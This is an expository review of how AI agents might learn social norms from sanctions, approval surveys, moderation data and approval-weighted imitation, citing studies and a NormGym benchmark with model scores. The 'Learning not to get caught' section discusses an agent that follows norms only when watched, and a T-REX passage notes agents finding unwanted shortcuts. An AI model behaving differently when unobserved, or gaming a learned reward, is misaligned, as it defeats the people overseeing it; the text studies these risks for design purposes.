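Oren and Meneguzzi point out that learning a norm from sanctions alone becomes difficult or impossible when nearly everyone complies, because there are few violations to punish. Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, therefore combined sanctions with evidence from compliance, which is informative when people give something up to comply. Their program assumes fixed probabilities that someone notices a violation and that whoever notices it reacts. The 2% at the red light could arise this way if bystanders notice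 one crossing in five and speak up about one in ten of those. The program also allows for a small chance that people punish an act that breaks no norm but offends their personal values.

For each possible norm, the program compares how well that norm and the absence of any norm predict its observations. In simulations where violations were rare, agents using the program followed the norms at least 70% of the time when there were many norms and up to 99% when there were few. Visible sanctions substantially increased the share of real norms the program found. Like the learner at the red light, though, the program depends on its assumed enforcement rates being roughly right.

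### Learning to predict disapproval

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn to predict what their group will punish. Each agent trains a classifier on a public record of past sanctions to estimate the probability that others would punish a given situation. The agent gets a bonus for punishing what the classifier predicts the group will punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

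In one of their games, agents plant and eat berries of three colors, and can punish one another. The berries grow faster when one color dominates. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one color, and they earned more on average than groups without it. But some groups with the classifier settled on blue, although half the agents preferred red and the other half green. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who didn't, the classifier learned this pattern and strengthened it. The sanctions accurately reflected the norm the group enforced, but none of its members would have chosen that norm.

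These agents treat every unused opportunity to punish as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of driving, where each moment that a driver within earshot doesn't honk counts as approval of the cars nearby. In the red-light example, the agents would count 588 approvals and 12 disapprovals. The classifier would estimate a 2% chance of a rebuke, well below its 50% threshold, and would class crossing as approved. An agent would then be penalized if it rebuked anyone for crossing. Comparing the 2% with the rate of rebukes for harmless acts, as in the calculation above, would avoid this mistake.

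Not every reaction is a sanction. Drivers honk to warn of danger as well as to complain, and agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' game sometimes zap a rival just to get at its berries. The researchers assume everyone knows which events are sanctions, but the public record still includes these zaps.

They also had to stop training the classifiers partway through. In a second game, in which agents clean up pollution, earnings rose quickly and then fell when the classifiers kept learning. One possible reason is that the group had eliminated a bad behavior, so the classifiers no longer received examples of it and stopped classifying it as wrong. Another is that agents were still zapping cooperative agents by accident, and the classifiers learned from this to classify cooperation as deserving punishment.

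### Faces, hints and deleted comments

Most disapproval is quieter than a yell or a zap. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded people's faces while they watched an agent do a task badly. A neural network trained on the recordings could rank events in the task from people's expressions. Live reactions also helped the agent improve. The network could even judge the movements of a robot arm, which it had not seen in training.

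This makes progress on detection, but the expressions were reactions to how well the agent did its task. A viewer may wince because a robot is clumsy or because it is rude, and may smile because it cuts in line efficiently. A learner that treats every smile as approval of the act would confuse skill with good conduct.

*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) compares several kinds of reaction in a simulated pandemic. If a sick agent visits a café, other agents can have it quarantined, warn it, or hint at disapproval by being cold. All of these are sanctions in the broad sense, which includes informal disapproval as well as formal penalties. Agents give a warning 50% of the weight of a quarantine, and a hint 30%. In the simulations, norms emerged faster when agents also learned from hints.

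Tzeng and colleagues note that an agent may wrongly think it caused another agent's coldness. In their simulation, a healthy agent also looks sick to others 20% of the time, so it can get a cold reception without having broken any rule. But the simulation assumes that all communication is honest, so its agents don't face the dishonesty that a learner would meet among people.

Online moderation leaves a clearer record, because a moderator who deletes a comment identifies exactly what was unacceptable. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2018) analyzed 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit communities over ten months. They trained models to predict removals in each community and looked at where the models agreed. Some norms, such as those against racist and homophobic abuse, applied across most of Reddit, while others applied only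 in certain groups of communities or in a single one.

Removals show what moderators disapprove of, and ordinary members may disagree. For example, communities widely removed abuse and criticism of moderators. Members probably disapprove of the abuse too, but many may want to be free to criticize moderators.

### NormGym

Language models could in principle combine all these kinds of evidence, since they already know a lot about how people express disapproval. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn a norm they have never seen before. The model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café where it has to sit down and then leave. The community has one hidden norm, made arbitrary so that the model cannot know it from training. The 50 norms include leaving only by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, forming a queue that bends to the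 left, and choosing a seating area by shirt color. Nothing stops agents from breaking the norm, but a red X then marks the violator for everyone to see.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and updates its written guess during them. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from. The researchers then hold the final guess fixed and test the newcomer in new episodes, in the same layout and in an unfamiliar one. The shortest route to its goals always breaks the norm. Joint success means completing the whole task without any violations. The table gives results in percent.

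| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Task success, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Best of four smaller open models | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100 |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 0 | 0 | 100 |

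GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it. An average person may do considerably worse than the human figure of 88%. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, an average of four people per norm, and the researchers counted only the best result for each norm because they wanted to confirm that people could solve the tasks.

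The models' guesses about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but dropped the belief only after it was penalized for a move of its own. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own experience. The setup may explain part of this difference, because the models' prompt and their memory of recent steps both highlighted the sanctions they had received themselves.

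The models also tended to infer rules that did not exist. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the separate rules were spurious, often restrictions on where agents could go. For one norm about queueing, it described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several off-limits areas.

Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, but training helped only a little. The best method taught the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions, and it raised joint success from 0% to 13.7%. Even then, the model barely changed its guesses in response to what others did.

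### Common but unsanctioned

A newcomer could do well in NormGym just by copying what everyone does, because nearly everyone follows the norm. To test for this, the researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit with no sanctions attached, such as always using the same exit or pausing after every move. A learner that confuses common behavior with required behavior should treat the habit as a rule.

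GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% on six of the eight norms, but it did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. In one of these, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the other agents' pauses and missed the rule about the door. So the model could usually tell a habit from a norm, though a common habit could mislead it. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one model on the norms that were easiest for it.

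The test also leaves out the hardest case for a learner, a common behavior that people disapprove of. The extra habits in NormGym were harmless, and most agents followed the real norm. At the red light, most people do what the norm forbids. Researchers could test this case by having most of the other agents break the norm and sanctioning only a few violations.

NormGym sanctions every violation immediately, so an act that draws no sanction must be allowed. After 173 unsanctioned moves, GPT-5.6 Sol should therefore have concluded that such moves were allowed. On a real street, people let most violations pass, so a model that reasoned this way would conclude that crossing on red is fine the first time nobody objected to it. A model trained to do well in NormGym could therefore become worse at learning norms that people enforce only occasionally.

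### Who punishes, and why

The red-light calculation treated the 12 rebukes as independent. If they all came from one retired teacher who sits by the crossing every morning, they are closer to one person's opinion than to 12 people's. Complaints to a council or a company raise the same problem, since a few persistent people may write most of them. A learner should therefore compare the number of people who objected with the number who had the chance to.

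People also choose whom they rebuke. Suppose teenagers made 300 of the crossings and drew all 12 rebukes, while adults made the other 300 and drew none. A learner that treats the two groups separately will find odds of about 5 billion to 1 that a norm forbids teenagers to cross on red, and 235 to 1 that no such norm applies to adults. Bystanders may hold teenagers to a stricter rule, but they may just as well object to both groups and be afraid to confront an adult. Similarly, if employees never criticize a manager for arriving late, a learner could wrongly infer that they don't mind.

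Some punishment falls on people who behave well. In *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 16 groups of participants around the world. Players could contribute money to a project that benefited everyone in their group, and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some places, players punished almost only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, sometimes so heavily that the option to punish no longer increased cooperation. This antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.

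A learner that sees players punish high contributors could infer a norm against generosity. That may be right if players dislike people who make others look bad, but an identical sanction could also come from a low contributor who was just penalized and is taking revenge on whoever he thinks was responsible.

Punishers can also act for profit. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, simulated agents that earn a net 15 points for punishing anyone who eats a forbidden berry. The agents learned to punish because it paid, whether the berry was poisonous or harmless, so their sanctions were no guide to which rule protected anyone. A second, pointless ban actually helped them learn to enforce the useful one, because it gave them more practice. (What arbitrary rules imply about morality is a separate question.)

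People seem to take a punisher's motives into account. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe (2023) gave participants stories about authorities in unfamiliar societies who decided whether to punish an act. The researchers varied what participants believed beforehand about the act and about the authority's impartiality. Participants used the authority's decision to update both beliefs at once.

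Suppose an impartial official punishes 80% of wrongful acts and 5% of harmless ones, while a biased official punishes 80% of a disliked person's acts, whether wrongful or harmless. An observer sees an official punish a disliked person. Beforehand, the observer gave a 50% probability to the act being wrong and a 50% probability to the official being biased. Both probabilities rise to 65%. If the observer had known that the official was impartial, the probability that the act was wrong would have risen to 94%.

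An observer who initially saw only a 10% chance that the act was wrong raises that estimate to just 17% after the punishment, while her estimate of the chance that the official is biased rises from 50% to 86%. A single punishment can convince one person that an act is wrong and another that the authority is unfair, even when both reason correctly. A learner that ignores motives would treat a biased official's decisions as if they were impartial.

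### Learning not to get caught

An agent can learn a norm from sanctions and still treat a sanction as only a loss to weigh against the benefit of breaking the norm. Suppose the agent gains 1 unit of reward from the time it saves by crossing on red, and loses 5 when it is rebuked. If 2% of crossings draw a rebuke, the average loss is only 0.1 per crossing, so the agent crosses. Raising the loss from a rebuke to 100 makes the average loss 2, so the agent waits. But if it can tell when bystanders are around, it does better still by waiting only when someone is watching.

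*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) distinguishes sanctions from the punishments of ordinary reinforcement learning, which are numbers that the agent tries to keep down. In the theory, a sanction is a message about what is appropriate, addressed to everyone who sees it or hears about it. On that view, an agent that overhears one rebuke at the red light learns something about crossing there, even if nobody ever rebukes the agent itself, and the lesson still applies when the street is deserted.

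Designers can make an agent follow norms even when unobserved by using rebukes only as evidence for a norm and giving the agent a separate reason to follow the norms it infers. Being alone then gives the agent no reason to break a norm, because it does not change the agent's estimate of what people disapprove of. Researchers cannot use NormGym to distinguish this agent from one that only avoids penalties, because the newcomer loses 20 points for every violation, twice the reward for completing a goal, whether or not another agent is nearby. They could let some violations go unseen and unpunished, let the newcomer know when this applies, and check whether it still follows the norm.

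## How can approval be measured, and what distorts the answers?

A learner that relies on rebukes may have to wait a long time, because people let most violations pass. Asking people what they think is quicker, and also works for acts that nobody has tried yet. But researchers can ask about approval in at least four ways, and it is easy to mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another:

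- Do you approve of this?
- Do you think other people approve of it?
- Is it allowed?
- Would you object if you saw it?

Suppose a park sign says that dogs must stay on the leash, but owners let them run loose every morning before eight, and nobody complains. A researcher asks 100 visitors about this tolerated violation. (The numbers are invented.)

| Question about loose dogs before eight | Visitors who say yes |
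|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 60 |
| Do you think most visitors approve? | 35 |
| Is it allowed? | 5 |
| Would you object if you saw it? | 3 |

Most of the 40 who disapprove keep quiet because confronting a stranger is unpleasant. The 60 who approve have no reason to say so, and the sign makes them think that others disapprove. A dog-walking robot would let the dog run if it learned from the last question, but would keep it on the leash if it learned from the question about what is allowed. Only "Do you approve?" measures the injunctive norm directly, and visitors are divided in their answers to it.

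Answers in real surveys also depend on whether the question is about punishment or disapproval. Zhang and Steinbach found that 62% of American drivers expected the police to catch someone going 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, while only 26% expected them to catch a drowsy driver. Yet more drivers expected the people close to them to disapprove of drowsy driving than of speeding. A learner that used the risk of punishment as a measure of disapproval would wrongly rank speeding as more disapproved of than drowsy driving.

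### Paying people to predict one another

In an ordinary survey, people lose nothing by answering carelessly or insincerely. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) had 199 participants read about a dictator game and rate each choice open to the dictator on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". To give participants a reason to think about their answers, the researchers then picked one choice at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. A participant who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money therefore has the best chance of earning the bonus if she ignores her own view and gives the rating she expects to be most common.

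Participants rated one of two versions of the game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and can give some of it away. In the "bully" version, both players start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The possible final divisions are the same in both versions. The table shows the average ratings for some of these divisions, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate).

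| Dictator's share, other player's share | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | +0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | +0.87 | +0.93 |

Participants thought it worse to take money than to withhold it, even when the other player ended up with the same amount, so Krupka and Weber predicted that more dictators would choose an equal split in the bully version. They tested this on 106 new dictators playing for real money. Excluding the nine who gave away more than half, 37% split equally in the bully version and 17% in the standard one. The choices implied that people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

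The ratings are useful for predicting behavior, but they measure a shared belief about approval rather than approval itself. This fits Krupka and Weber's definition of a social norm as a collective perception of what is appropriate, but it is a problem for a learner that has to identify what people themselves approve of. In the park, 60 visitors approve of loose dogs but only 35 think that most others do. If a researcher paid visitors to match one another's ratings, most would probably rate loose dogs as inappropriate, and the researcher would find a norm that most of them don't privately support.

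People also have to give a rating even when there is no shared view to match. When rating the choice to give away the whole $10 in the standard version, 43% chose "very appropriate" and 26% chose "very inappropriate". The average of +0.18 looks like mild approval even though the ratings were split, so a learner also needs to see their spread.

Self-interest seems to have little effect on the ratings, which is a strength of the method. In a follow-up also titled *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found them stable across the three roles.

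### Labeling facts and judging violations

Developers often pay people to label facts, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and then automatically apply a rule to those labels, instead of asking people to judge whether the comment breaks the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two methods give the same result.

The researchers wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each one prohibited three features. The pet code, for example, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. One group labeled only the features, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the three. Another group read the rule and judged whether each item broke it. For each rule there were 2,000 photos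 or comments, and 20 people from each group labeled each one.

Labeling facts produced more violations under all four rules, although the two procedures should logically agree. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments, 37.8% of the meals, and 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. Telling the people who labeled facts what the features were for did not remove the difference.

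Models trained on the factual labels were also harsher. Measured against the direct judgments, they wrongly reported violations more often than models trained on those judgments. On average, training on factual labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

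Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong verdict could harm someone. They leave open which procedure is correct. The choice can easily reverse a decision. If 60% of people call a dog large but only 43% say it breaks the pet code, a majority vote bans the dog when people are asked about its size and admits it when they are asked about the code.

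Direct judgments cost a little more because they take longer. The whole study cost about $24,000, or roughly 5 cents per label. But even direct judgments show only whether people think something is allowed, not whether they approve of it. A person can agree that a dog breaks the pet code and still think the code is silly.

Some questions that sound factual contain a judgment. In focus groups with 58 drivers, Steinbach and colleagues found that people who don't know the posted limit judge whether another driver is speeding mainly by whether he keeps pace with traffic and seems able to drive safely in the conditions. A labeler who marks "speeding" in clips without a visible sign may well treat a car doing 80 as legal if the cars around it are also doing 80.

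### Flattering answers

People may also say what makes them look good. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, 78% of drivers said they drove more safely than others, and 1% said they drove less safely. Many of the 78% may believe they are safer, and if so, promising anonymity won't make their answers more accurate.

A list experiment can help when people are hiding their real views. Researchers give one group a list of controversial statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.9, about 80% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer to it.

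Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, used this method in a survey of about 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35. When asked directly, 82% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The estimate from the list experiment was 80%, so there was little sign that the men were hiding their views on this sensitive subject.

A list experiment is much less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 people and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 2.5 points for a direct question and about 12 points for a list experiment, assuming the list counts have a standard deviation of 1. A list experiment would need about 25 times as many people to match the direct question's precision. The Saudi comparison could therefore have missed a bias of a few points. List experiments also estimate approval only for a group, so they can't show which individuals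 approve.

### Misjudged majorities

Even people who answer honestly can be wrong about one another. Bursztyn and colleagues brought together 500 married men in Riyadh for their main experiment, in sessions of 30 from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the 29 others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But when the researchers paid participants to guess accurately how many others in their session agreed, about three-quarters guessed too low.

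Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Most people hold a view but wrongly think that most others reject it, so they keep quiet and reinforce one another's mistake. In another Saudi survey, misperceptions were very small among men who often discussed the subject and very large among men who rarely did. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite research showing that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

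A researcher can detect such a mistake by asking people both what they think and what they believe others think. This doubles the number of questions, and it works only if people answer honestly about their own view. Correcting the mistake changes the beliefs that the researcher set out to measure. Bursztyn and colleagues told half of the participants how many men in their session had agreed. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the informed men chose the app, compared with 23% of the uninformed men.

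Three to five months later, the informed men still believed that more of their neighbors supported women working. About 16% of them reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other group. A learner that had measured the men's beliefs before the experiment would have needed to measure them again.

### Condemning speeding, tolerating 33 mph

People often condemn a type of behavior in general but tolerate particular instances of it. For example, most drivers that Steinbach and colleagues studied thought speed limits were appropriate, but many accepted going about 10 mph over them. In Zhang and Steinbach's survey, only 47% supported cameras that automatically ticket drivers for going more than 10 mph over the limit on residential streets. Some of the others may object to cameras rather than tolerate the speed. Support also depends on the place. Steinbach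 and colleagues found that nearly three in four drivers supported automated enforcement where speed-related crashes are especially likely.

Answers about "speeding" are hard to interpret partly because many drivers think it begins only at speeds where they expect the police to act. A driver who calls speeding unacceptable may therefore mean 40 mph in a 25 mph zone and not object to 33. Answers can also depend on whose driving the question is about. Drivers were more willing to accept speed-limiting technology in the cars of some other groups, such as young drivers and proven offenders, than in their own.

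The remedy is to describe a specific speed, road and driver, as Jackson did with his hospital situations. But the number of cases grows quickly. Eight speeds combined with ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as rain or a child at the curb, make 8,192 cases. With 20 raters per case at 5 cents a rating, rating them all would cost about $8,200, and each further circumstance would double that. The designer also has to think of the circumstances beforehand. Raters can't excuse a driver for rushing a choking child to the hospital if the description doesn't mention the child.

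### Finding the norms a robot needs

People can supply some of these details if researchers let them list the norms first. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (2020), Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a restaurant and a beach. For each picture, participants had a minute to type what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here". On average, they listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per place.

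Most prescriptions were specific to one place. Of the 80 most common ones (ten for each of eight places), 70 appeared in only one place's list, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. A robot would therefore need to recognize where it is to tell which norms apply.

Free listing misses norms that people know but don't happen to think of. In a second study, Malle and colleagues showed 100 people actions from the lists and asked whether each was prescribed or prohibited in a given place. Participants almost unanimously recognized the prescriptions for that place, although few had come up consistently in the free lists. They recognized prohibitions less reliably. Designers who rely on what comes to mind first could easily leave out things a robot must not do.

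Both tasks are about what is required or forbidden, so they would probably reveal the park's leash rule but not that visitors tolerate loose dogs before eight. Malle and colleagues also want to measure how strongly people demand each action, on a scale from −1 (strongest prohibition) to +1 (strongest prescription). They treat this as separate from how many people comply, but by their definition, people have a norm only if enough of them both demand the action and do it. A rule against crossing on red that most pedestrians endorse but break might not qualify as a norm.

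To refine the list, Malle and colleagues propose a game in which the robot describes what it plans to do and people from the community act as teachers and correct it. If a nurse's assistant robot plans to walk into a patient's room, for example, a teacher could tell it to announce itself first. Because the robot only describes its plans or acts in virtual reality, it can propose forbidden actions without hurting anyone. This could help it learn prohibitions, which are hard to observe where people rarely break them. The game takes a lot of teachers' time, and Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the full system when they published the proposal.

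## Can demonstrations be reweighted by approval?

A designer can use approval ratings to change how much each demonstration counts in training. Ordinary behavior cloning counts every recorded choice equally. Weighted cloning gives each choice a weight w(s,a), which is higher for actions that people approve of, and maximizes the sum of w(s,a) log π(a|s) over all recorded choices.

Suppose people took action a in situation s a total of n(s,a) times. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the sum, so n(s,a)w(s,a)/π(a|s) must be the same for every action. The learned policy is therefore

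π(a|s) = f(a|s) w(s,a) / Σ f(b|s) w(s,b),

where f(a|s) is the share of people who chose a, and the sum runs over every action b. In other words, the agent takes each action in proportion to how often people took it, multiplied by its weight.

Suppose raters give waiting at the red light 5 and crossing 2, on a scale from 1 to 5. With these ratings as weights, the probability of crossing is

(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) = 1.2/3.2 = 37.5%.

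The agent crosses less often than people do, but it still breaks the rule 37.5% of the time. An agent that always takes the most likely action would now wait, because the probability of crossing is below half. But if 900 of the 1,000 pedestrians had crossed, the same ratings would give a 78% probability of crossing, and that agent would cross every time.

### From ratings to weights

The result also depends on how the raters' scale is numbered. If it ran from 0 to 4, the same answers would be 4 and 1, and the agent would cross 27% of the time. On a scale from −2 to +2, they would be +2 and −1. With a negative weight, the sum grows without limit as the probability of crossing approaches zero, so training would eliminate any action that scored even slightly below zero.

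Exponentiating the ratings avoids this. Each demonstration gets the weight e^(kr), where r is its rating and k determines how much each point matters. The weight is always positive, and adding a constant to every rating leaves the relative weights unchanged. An even simpler scheme discards every demonstration rated below a cut-off and counts the rest equally. The table shows how often the agent crosses under each scheme.

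| Weighting | Agent crosses if 600 of 1,000 people did | Agent crosses if 900 of 1,000 people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| Raw ratings, 5 and 2 | 37.5% | 78% |
| Exponentiated, k = 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| Exponentiated, k = 1 | 6.9% | 31% |
| Exponentiated, k = 2 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Cut-off at 3 | 0% | 0% |

The cut-off looks best here, but it is sensitive to small changes in the ratings. If the average rating for crossing rose from 2.9 to 3.1, the agent would go from never crossing to crossing 60% of the time. With exponentiated ratings, the agent's behavior changes more smoothly, but the designer can't determine from the ratings which k to use.

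The weight needed also depends on how common the violation is, which raters aren't asked about. To make the agent wait 95% of the time, each instance of waiting must count 28.5 times as much as each crossing if 600 people crossed, and 171 times as much if 900 did. A designer could cancel this effect by dividing each rating by the action's frequency. That would remove the descriptive norm's influence, but the agent would still violate the injunctive norm by crossing 2/7 of the time, or 29%, however many people crossed.

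### When almost nobody complies

Stop signs need much larger weights, if Tesla is right that only 0.5% of drivers stop fully. Of 100,000 clips of cars at stop signs, 500 would then show a full stop and 99,500 would not. For the agent to stop fully 95% of the time, the weight w on each full stop must satisfy

500w / (500w + 99,500) = 0.95,

which gives w = 3,781. Ratings of 5 for a full stop and 1 for a rolling stop would fall far short of this, and the agent would stop fully at only 2.5% of signs. Exponentiated ratings could reach 3,781 with k at about 2.06, but each point on the scale would then multiply the weight by nearly 8, along with any error in the rating.

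Large weights also make the data less informative. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,990,000² / 7,148,080,000 ≈ 554.

The designer has 100,000 clips but learns roughly as much as she would from 554. The agent also copies any peculiarity of the 500 full stops. If 50 of those drivers stayed at the sign for half a minute to read a text, the agent would wait half a minute at 9.5% of signs.

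Labeling errors do even more damage. Suppose the software that finds full stops mislabels one in a thousand rolling stops as full stops. About 100 rolling stops then get the weight of 3,781, and the agent's rate of full stops falls from 95% to about 80%.

Recording more examples of compliance helps more than increasing the weights. With 10,000 more full stops, perhaps recorded from paid drivers, a weight of 180 would be enough, and the effective sample size would rise to about 11,600.

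Reweighting cannot teach an agent an action that nobody demonstrated. Suppose the crossing has a button that calls the green signal, and none of the thousand pedestrians pressed it. Raters might give pressing it a 5, but its frequency is zero, and zero times any weight is zero. A neural network might still press the button if it had seen people do so at other crossings, but it would be relying on those demonstrations.

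### Confidence and rankings

Researchers developed weighted imitation mainly to deal with demonstrators' lack of skill. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) uses a confidence score r, the probability that a recorded action came from an optimal demonstrator. If the scores are correct, weighting each action by r/α recovers the optimal demonstrators' behavior exactly, where α is the share of the data they produced.

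They justify the method by arguing that judging is easier than performing. A basketball fan can recognize a bad pass without being able to make a good one. The same probably holds for norms, since a pedestrian who crosses on red can still judge that people should wait.

In experiments with simulated robots, one well-trained controller and two half-trained ones supplied equal amounts of data, and a classifier standing in for human labelers scored 20% of it. One of the two proposed methods estimated the missing scores and reweighted all the data, while the other modeled the mixture of good and bad behavior directly. Both did much better than imitation that ignored the scores, and they still worked fairly well when the scores contained random errors.

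An approval rating differs from a confidence score, though. A rating of 2 out of 5 means that the rater disapproved, not that there was a 40% chance a good pedestrian would have crossed. Some confidence scores would favor the violation. In a later comparison, *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) used the demonstrator's reward on the task as the score. At the red light, this score would give more weight to the people who crossed, because they saved time.

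Some methods estimate confidence in demonstrations without labels, but *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that the estimates tend to drift toward poor demonstrations when those are the most common. Where most pedestrians cross on red, such a method would probably assign the highest confidence to the violators.

Rankings avoid the dependence on frequency. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. If J(i) and J(j) are the total rewards of two demonstrations, the model gives the probability that j ranks higher as

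e^(J(j)) / (e^(J(i)) + e^(J(j))).

Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the ranking, and a second step trains an agent to maximize the reward. Suppose raters compare pedestrians who waited with pedestrians who crossed, and 90% of the time they prefer the one who waited. The reward for waiting is then ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than the reward for crossing, whether 600 people crossed or 900, so an agent that maximizes the reward always waits.

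T-REX can also produce behavior that nobody demonstrated, because the agent tries out actions for itself. Brown and colleagues gave it 12 ranked demonstrations by partly trained agents in each of eight Atari games, and it beat the best demonstration in seven. In *Q\*bert* it scored about 32,300, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

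That freedom could help an agent learning norms discover the button at the crossing, but it could also lead the agent to a shortcut that scores well under the learned reward and that people would hate. The learned reward can also be wrong. In the game *Hero*, T-REX scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored over 13,000.

Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare videos of the games and choose the better performance. The workers' rankings agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. The method would work the same way if workers chose the more acceptable behavior, but in this experiment they judged skill.

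*TROFI* (2025) applies the method to a fixed, recorded dataset and needs rankings for only some of it. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) needs no human rankings. It adds random noise to an imitating agent's actions and assumes that noisier runs are worse. This assumption is sensible for measuring skill but would fail at the red light. A clone crosses 60% of the time and a purely random agent 50%, so noisier runs contain fewer crossings, and the method would learn that waiting is bad.

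### Removing bad behavior or labeling it

An agent often has to predict what other people will do, and down-weighting violations makes its predictions worse. A self-driving car approaching the red light needs to account for the 60% of pedestrians who will step into the road. If it learned about pedestrians only from behavior above an approval cut-off, it would predict that all of them will wait.

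One solution is to train a separate predictor on the original data, which is easy if the car already has separate components for predicting and planning. Another is to keep every demonstration but label it as good or bad. The model learns what people do under each label, and the designer has it generate behavior labeled "good". The table applies when the same model chooses the agent's actions and predicts other people's.

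| Training | Agent crosses | Agent predicts that others cross |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted cloning | 60% | 60% |
| Raw ratings as weights | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Cut-off | 0% | 0% |
| Labels, crossing always "bad" | 0% | 60% |

Only the labeled data give the right answer in both columns. But asking for "good" behavior is still equivalent to weighting each action by the probability that it gets the "good" label, so labeling errors are dangerous when violations are common. If labelers mark 1% of the 99,500 rolling stops as good, there will be 995 "good" rolling stops and 500 "good" full stops. An agent asked for good driving would then roll through two-thirds of stop signs. A cut-off with the same error rate would do no better.

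*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared weighting, filtering and labelling training text. A language model learns by imitating what people have written, so its training data, including any insults, are demonstrations of a kind. The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one of three tasks, an automatic classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, or roughly how likely it was to drive someone out of a discussion. The other two tasks concerned private information and badly formatted code.

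Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score. It lowered the average toxicity of the model's own text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and generally preserved its other abilities. Filtering, which removes whole documents using a score cut-off, also reduced unwanted content substantially, but it harmed general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks.

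Exponentiated weights reduced unwanted content only slightly and made the models less capable. The weighting formula may explain part of this, since toxicity scores run only from 0 to 1. With a weighting strength of k = 1, a sentence that is certainly toxic still keeps 37% of the weight of a clean one. But Korbak and colleagues tried different values of k, so a badly chosen k can't be the whole explanation.

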